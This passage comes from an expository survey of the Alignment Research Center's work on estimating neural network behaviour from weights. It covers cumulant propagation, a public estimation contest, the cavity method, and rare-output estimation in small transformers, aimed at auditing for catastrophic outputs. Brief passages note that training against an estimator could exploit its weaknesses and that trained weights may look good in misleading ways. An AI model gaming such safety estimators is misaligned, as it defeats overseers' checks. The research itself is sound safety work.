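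Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using 2³⁴ samples per network as the reference. With 4 hidden layers, the best versions needed fewer operations than sampling for the same error across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The advantage was typically a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more. With 2 hidden layers, it was a factor of about 1,000. With 8, the algorithms fell behind sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error relative to the output variance is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends on K. If so, a higher order K helps only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

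These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, for which answering zero would do as well as sampling. They replaced the last ReLU in the 4-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output is a probability. Third-order cumulant propagation used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. For probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the probability, while answering zero has an error of 100%. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

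Cumulant propagation and BP both pass summaries through a system and treat whatever the summaries omit as independent. The main difference is that cumulant propagation has a sequence of corrections, controlled by K. Raising K takes more computation, and the rate at which the error falls with width is known. Plain BP has no such parameter. The loop series and Kikuchi's clusters add corrections to it, but they are reliable only if the contributions of longer loops or larger clusters decay. In a feedforward network, each layer depends only on the one before it, so cumulant propagation also has no fixed point to find and avoids the problems of convergence and of choosing between solutions.

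Estimators that rely on a Gaussian approximation are weaker on deep networks, because small deviations from the approximation accumulate from layer to layer. The SK model similarly shows that many covariances of order 1/√n can add up to a large effect. It is an open problem whether any mechanistic estimator matches sampling when the number of layers grows along with the width, or when the width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero.

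### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC ran a public contest on this problem with the platform AIcrowd. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but the rules allowed any method. Contestants submitted a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. AIcrowd ranked the programs by their mean squared error on the last layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget they used. Using less than a certain share, 10% in the later rounds, did not improve the score further.

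A warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons each. The best entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with small trained networks that adjusted its estimates. The organisers raised the number of layers to 32 for Phase 1, which began in June 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

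Sampling performed best at this depth. The organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. An entrant who writes as jamesrahenry describes how one team tested how well the standard formulas could do by replacing each approximated quantity with its true value. Even then, the formulas would have placed only about fifth. Another team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that its sampler scored 23 times better than its covariance-based estimator, which had lost even to plain Monte Carlo.

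The successful samplers chose their inputs carefully. Scaling the input of a ReLU network scales its output by the same factor, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams used a Kerdock design, a fixed set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over the sphere. For every polynomial of degree up to 5, the average over these directions equals the average over the whole sphere. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with this design, compared with 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling (lower is better). The method is the same for every network and runs the network on each direction, so it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

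A comparison in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* shows how much the outcome depended on the shape of the network. The table gives the squared error of an analytic method divided by that of plain sampling with the same amount of compute. Values below 1 mean the analytic method had the lower error.

| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
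|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

The two approaches perform almost equally well on the Phase 1 networks, which have width 256 and 32 layers, so a better choice of inputs was enough to put sampling ahead. Phase 1 is evidence against the formulas known at the time, in a regime where Wu and colleagues had already found that their methods break down. It can't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a suitable estimator exists.

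For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider (1,024 neurons per layer) and shallower (16 layers) to make cumulant methods more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's 4-layer experiments. If the conjectured error bound describes the actual error, this change alone should reduce the error of third-order propagation by a factor of about 500. Sampling gained no comparable advantage, because the budget still allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs.

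The ranking of the methods did reverse. In September 2026, 504aldo published a cumulant-based entry in *Everything we tried*. It was then in around tenth place, with a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By the same account, pure sampling would have scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times worse. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, had a squared error of 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ before the adjustment for compute used. Successive versions reduced this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ by adding third-order cumulants, then halved that with an approximation to the fourth order.

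Much of the work went into compressing the standard third-order algorithm, which would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7 on these networks. Each ReLU layer creates some deviation from the Gaussian distribution, and the later weights carry it forward. 504aldo found that every layer's contribution still mattered at the output, and that leaving out even one roughly quadrupled the error. Contributions from layers further back could be compressed, but only to a limited extent.

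This entry's fourth-order approximation depends on 16 constants, one per layer, that 504aldo fitted to eight of the public networks, so it is not deduced purely from the weights. The Alignment Research Center is less interested in finely tuned constants and heavy sampling than in mechanistic methods, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. 504aldo reported that the leading entries were slightly more accurate and used about 15% of the budget instead of 25%, but that their authors had not disclosed how the entries worked.

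These standings were provisional. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the prizes for the best score depend on a final run of one chosen entry per team on networks no contestant has seen. The public leaderboard had already proved unreliable at the end of Phase 1, when, according to jamesrahenry, the organisers removed two entries whose scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain.

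## Independence assumptions in trained neural networks

The networks in ARC's contest had independent weights because they were untrained. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another. Even so, independence assumptions, once corrected, can give provably exact predictions of a network's average performance after training on random data. These predictions require only the distribution of the data and the training procedure, whereas estimating what a particular trained network does requires its weights. No comparable guarantee exists for such estimates, and experiments on small language models have had mixed results.

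### A learning curve for linear regression

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of examples or the length of training. Gardner's calculation for the perceptron can't provide the curve for a particular training method, because it describes all the weights that fit the data rather than the ones that method reaches. Describing the weights it reaches requires following the training step by step.

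Linear regression is simple enough to check by hand. Take N examples with d inputs each, and let α = d/N. The inputs Xᵢⱼ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and an unknown vector θ determines the labels, yᵢ = Σⱼ Xᵢⱼθⱼ. Let e be the current weights minus θ, and let rᵢ = Σⱼ Xᵢⱼeⱼ be the residual on example i, meaning the prediction minus the label. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes the error of weight j to

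eⱼ′ = eⱼ − η Σᵢ Xᵢⱼrᵢ.

In the sum over i, the terms with Xᵢⱼ² add up to eⱼ. Because the starting weights are independent of the data, the remaining terms act as Gaussian noise, with variance α if the errors start with mean square 1. After one step, the mean square of the errors is therefore (1 − η)² + η²α. With twice as many examples as weights (α = 1/2) and η = 1/2, this is 0.375.

If the examples were still independent of the weights at the second step, that step would shrink the error by the same factor, to 0.141. This value is correct when each step uses new examples. When both steps use the same examples, the correct value for large N is 0.227, so the independence assumption makes training look faster than it is.

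The error arises because example i has already influenced the weights. Its share of eⱼ′ is −ηXᵢⱼrᵢ, and the new prediction on example i multiplies this by Xᵢⱼ again. The squares don't cancel, and their sum over j is α, so

rᵢ′ = z − ηαrᵢ,

where z is the Gaussian residual that the example would have had if it had taken no part in the first step. The correction has the same origin as the reaction term in the TAP equations for the SK model. It also predicts overfitting. After one step, the mean squared residual is 0.188 on a new example but only 0.094 on the training examples.

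### The dynamical cavity method

Physicists have used this comparison between a trained example and an unseen one for decades. *Mean-field theory of learning* defines the cavity activation as a perceptron's output on an example left out of its training. This activation is Gaussian because the perceptron's weights don't depend on the example. The paper then calculates how training on the example shifts the activation. *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model* (2017) instead adds one new variable to the system, treats its effect on the others as a small perturbation, and requires the new variable to behave like a typical one. The resulting equations go back to work on spin glasses by Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius in 1982.

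Mathematicians had proved such equations by other routes. Dandi, Gamarnik and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Asymptotics for First-Order Algorithms Through the Dynamical Cavity Method*, turned the cavity argument itself into a proof. Their theorem covers algorithms that alternate between multiplying by a random matrix or its transpose and applying a function to each coordinate. Gradient descent on a model with one layer of weights has this form, and so does AMP. The prediction on a single example at step t behaves like

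bᵗ = zᵗ + α Σ E[∂vᵗ⁻¹/∂hˢ] uˢ, with s running over the earlier steps.

Here zᵗ is Gaussian, uˢ is the derivative of the loss on this example at step s, and the expectation measures how strongly a weight responds to its gradient hˢ at that step. In the regression example, uˢ is the residual and the response is −η, which gives the correction −ηαrᵢ.

The proof sets one entry Xᵢⱼ of the data matrix to zero and expands weight j in powers of that entry. The zeroth-order term leads to zᵗ and the first-order term to the sum. Everything else is of order 1/√N. A unit change in Xᵢⱼ can change weight j, which it multiplies, by an amount of order 1. The difficult part for Dandi and colleagues was to show that its indirect effect on every other weight is smaller by a factor of √N. For AMP, the algorithm's reaction term removes the first-order term.

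The theorem requires independent inputs with light tails, functions with bounded slopes, and a number of training steps that stays fixed as the problem size N grows. Gaussian and random-sign inputs lead to the same limit. The result describes only averages over examples and weights, such as the training error or the fraction of weights in a given range, and the calculation does not use an actual set of trained weights.

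Real data also violate the assumption of independent inputs. One can replace the data with Gaussian data with the same means and covariances, which is reasonable if the model's predictions depend on sums of many weakly related inputs. This approximation fails when the relevant information lies in higher-order relations. Suppose that each example consists of three inputs of ±1, whose product is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with all allowed combinations equally likely. In both classes each input has mean 0 and any two are independent, so the Gaussian versions of the two classes are identical. Under the approximation, no classifier can beat chance, although a small network can separate the original classes perfectly. Including third-order cumulants would fix this case, but classes that differ only in the product of ten inputs would require tenth-order cumulants.

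### How training changes the cumulants

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their high-order cumulants are small. When the weights have random signs, most contributions to these cumulants cancel. Training selects weights for their joint effect, so it can remove this cancellation.

A quadratic function shows how large the change can be. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the function

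f = Σ λᵢ(xᵢ² − 1)

has a cumulant of order r equal to 2ʳ⁻¹(r − 1)! Σ λᵢʳ, for every r from 2 upwards. Suppose there are 256 inputs and f has variance 1. If all the λᵢ have the same size and random signs, the fourth cumulant is about 0.05 and f is nearly Gaussian. A network trained to respond to a single input might instead compute f = (x₁² − 1)/√2. This also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 12 and its sixth is 480. It exceeds 5 with probability 0.0045, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance does so with probability 0.0000003.

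The Alignment Research Center encountered this problem in networks with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. The alternative is to write the network's output, before the final activation function, as a polynomial in the Hermite basis. The coefficients of degree d form a table with d indices. Every cumulant of the output is a sum of products of these tables in which each index appears twice and is summed over. In the quadratic example, the only table has the λᵢ on its diagonal, and these sums reduce to Σ λᵢʳ.

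The estimator receives the tables as advice. They fit within the allowed length if the number of samples to be matched is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them during training. In general the sums have infinitely many terms. Brute force is fast enough if the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input. For less extreme widths, ARC was still looking for an efficient method when it described this work in 2025.

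### Rare outputs of small transformers

The most direct tests on trained networks concern rare outputs of language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a score to every possible next token. The task was to estimate the probability that a chosen token gets the highest score on a random input.

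"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested eight types of input distribution, such as English words, Python code or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. For each type and model, about 4.3 billion random inputs were run to estimate the true output probabilities, and up to 256 target tokens were selected with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

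Two of the methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the target more likely, then weight each one by how probable it was under the original distribution. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to adjust the probabilities at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly make the target more likely.

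The other two methods examine the model's internal activations. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies the presumption of independence to the activations just before the model computes its scores:

1. Record the activations on n random inputs and rescale them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
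2. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would make the model output the target.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target. (independence presumed)

With 65,000 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting avoids checking them one by one. In the ideal case, where a and b are independent and contribute equally, an event of probability p requires about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p.

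Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight types of input. The method in the first row always gives the same estimate, chosen to minimise the loss, and represents ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
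|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat the constant but did worse than both importance sampling methods, and its advantage over the constant was smaller on the two deeper models. It fell furthest behind MHIS on the four-layer model, on prompts that set up a pattern such as "A for American R for Return". QLD had a loss of 2.39 there, barely better than the constant's 2.50, while MHIS reached 0.55.

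The independence assumption is part of the problem. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the sampling methods. Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. Suppose a and b are each non-zero on one input in a thousand, are equally likely to be +1 or −1 when non-zero, and are never non-zero together. They are uncorrelated. If the target requires both to be +1, it never occurs, but QLD gives it a probability of one in four million because it treats them as independent.

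Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, a weakness these experiments did not expose. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Wu and Hilton also want alternatives to importance sampling because training a model to lower its estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

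### Later results on the same models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same transformers and inputs but objected to a step in the original scoring. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero, so they didn't need the adjustment. Without it, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but systematically overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

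Their own method works with activations but replaces the recombination step. It starts with a population of activation vectors, discards those whose score for the target is furthest below the highest score, then copies the survivors and perturbs the copies at random. It repeats these steps with a higher threshold each round. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survive each round, so thirty rounds that each keep half the population give an estimate of about one in a billion.

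The ranking depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When the weights were about equal, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates had much more weight, QLD did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A safety auditor might prefer that bias, but it is an accidental result of the wrong independence assumption and could have the opposite sign on another model.

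The new method still assumes independence, because it draws the perturbed activations from a fitted distribution in which the rescaled coordinates are independent. In tuning runs, fitting a Gaussian typically gave about five times the loss of fitting a distribution with heavier tails. The heavier-tailed version still severely underestimated some tokens, most visibly on hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu traced these errors to tails that did not match those of the real activations.

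Both studies used single-token events and models with at most four layers. They also provide little evidence about mechanistic estimation in ARC's sense, because QLD and the new method both extrapolate from sampled activations. Neither study tested a method that deduces the distribution of activations from the weights.

### Structure as advice

If a mechanistic estimate for a trained network were badly wrong, ARC would expect to find a structural reason. This expectation rests on the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023. It holds that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher that ARC published, applies the principle to a network whose behaviour is many standard deviations from an estimate that works on random networks.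 Someone should then be able to identify the structure responsible and supply it to the estimator as advice.

Unusual weights have a short description. If random weights have some property with probability 2⁻ᵏ, one can specify any weights with that property in about k fewer bits than usual by giving their position in a list of all such weights. But making the list takes exponential time, so this description is useless to an estimator. ARC is therefore interested in descriptions that are both short and fast to use. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the weights of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, but using that description means repeating the training. The proposed advice is a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

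A related idea is to find a different distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The perceptron case suggests this approach, since estimates for reachable solutions needed a different weighting from estimates for typical ones. If such a distribution exists and has a short description, estimating a trained network becomes an average-case problem again.

Because advice is useful only if it can be found, the Alignment Research Center has a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, in which a second algorithm observes training and writes the explanation as the weights develop. This second algorithm may take at most a constant times as long as training. The estimator doesn't have to be able to verify the explanation. For example, if a training procedure tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output, an algorithm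 that observes the search can report that the result is unusual, even though there may be no short proof of this.

Without a limit on the time allowed for finding advice, the no-coincidence principle would be very hard to refute, because one could blame any failed estimate on undiscovered advice. The version with observed training is easier to refute, but there is no worked example to test it on. ARC has acknowledged that it does not have a single non-trivial problem of this type that it fully understands, and calls continued failure to find one a potential "huge red flag".

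Real inputs are a further difficulty, since most tests so far use explicitly specified distributions. ARC is willing to learn the input distribution from samples, but still insists on analysing the model mechanistically. Its justification is that training has optimised the weights to look good, possibly in misleading ways, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

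### Barriers to combining arguments

A trained network probably contains many kinds of structure, so an estimator would have to combine several pieces of advice. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) found that combining advice is hard even in simple problems. They started from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could then correct them. One way to make this precise is to require the error to be uncorrelated with each estimate that went into the answer, over a stated distribution of problems.

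Their first test was the expected product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. It equals a sum over all ways of pairing up the variables, where each pairing contributes the product of its covariances. For four variables with covariances Cᵢⱼ it is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

For twenty variables there are about 655 million pairings. If one argument sums the pairings in a set S and another sums those in a set T, adding the results counts the shared pairings twice. If the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, and S and T each contain s pairings and share o of them, the best linear combination weights each result by s/(s + o).

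Finding o can be intractable, even when both sums are easy to compute. Christiano and colleagues proved this by turning any 3-SAT formula into two such sets. The pairings in S correspond to assignments of the variables, and those in T to ways of satisfying every clause, so the number of pairings in both sets is the number of solutions. Anyone who could always find the correct weights could therefore count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. An approximate method exists, but its running time grows without limit as the arguments get closer to duplicating each other. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method, linear or not, merges these arguments exactly.

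The permanent of a matrix can be estimated by replacing each entry with the average of its row, the average of its column, or the average of the whole matrix. Linear regression combines these three estimates into one whose errors are uncorrelated with each of them, but the result can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries and its permanent therefore cannot be negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate never gives a negative answer for such a matrix, but its errors are no longer uncorrelated with the three estimates. Christiano and colleagues concluded that requiring uncorrelated errors was the wrong criterion, but they had no satisfactory replacement.

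The matching sampling principle avoids part of this difficulty because it requires a single explanation and compares the resulting error with that of sampling. It does not provide a way to build that explanation from many separate observations about a network.

Arguments can also be misleading. If a quantity is a sum of positive and negative terms, an argument that computes only the positive ones will raise the estimate. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising arguments for each computation they contain. This would favour short explanations over long selective ones, but a selective argument could still distort the estimate. The danger is greater in ARC's intended application, where developers would train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is low. Training could then exploit any weakness in the estimator instead of making the model safer.

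### Obfuscated programs

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. It scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. The scrambled code then hides how the original program was organised. ARC accepts that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

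These studies give no evidence that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. The possibility of obfuscation still rules out a method that works on every possible set of weights, just as methods that look only at local neighbourhoods fail on XORSAT because of its hidden equations. ARC again proposes observing training and recording each structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. This changes the original problem, because the estimator now needs the history of the weights as well as their final values, and someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that history.
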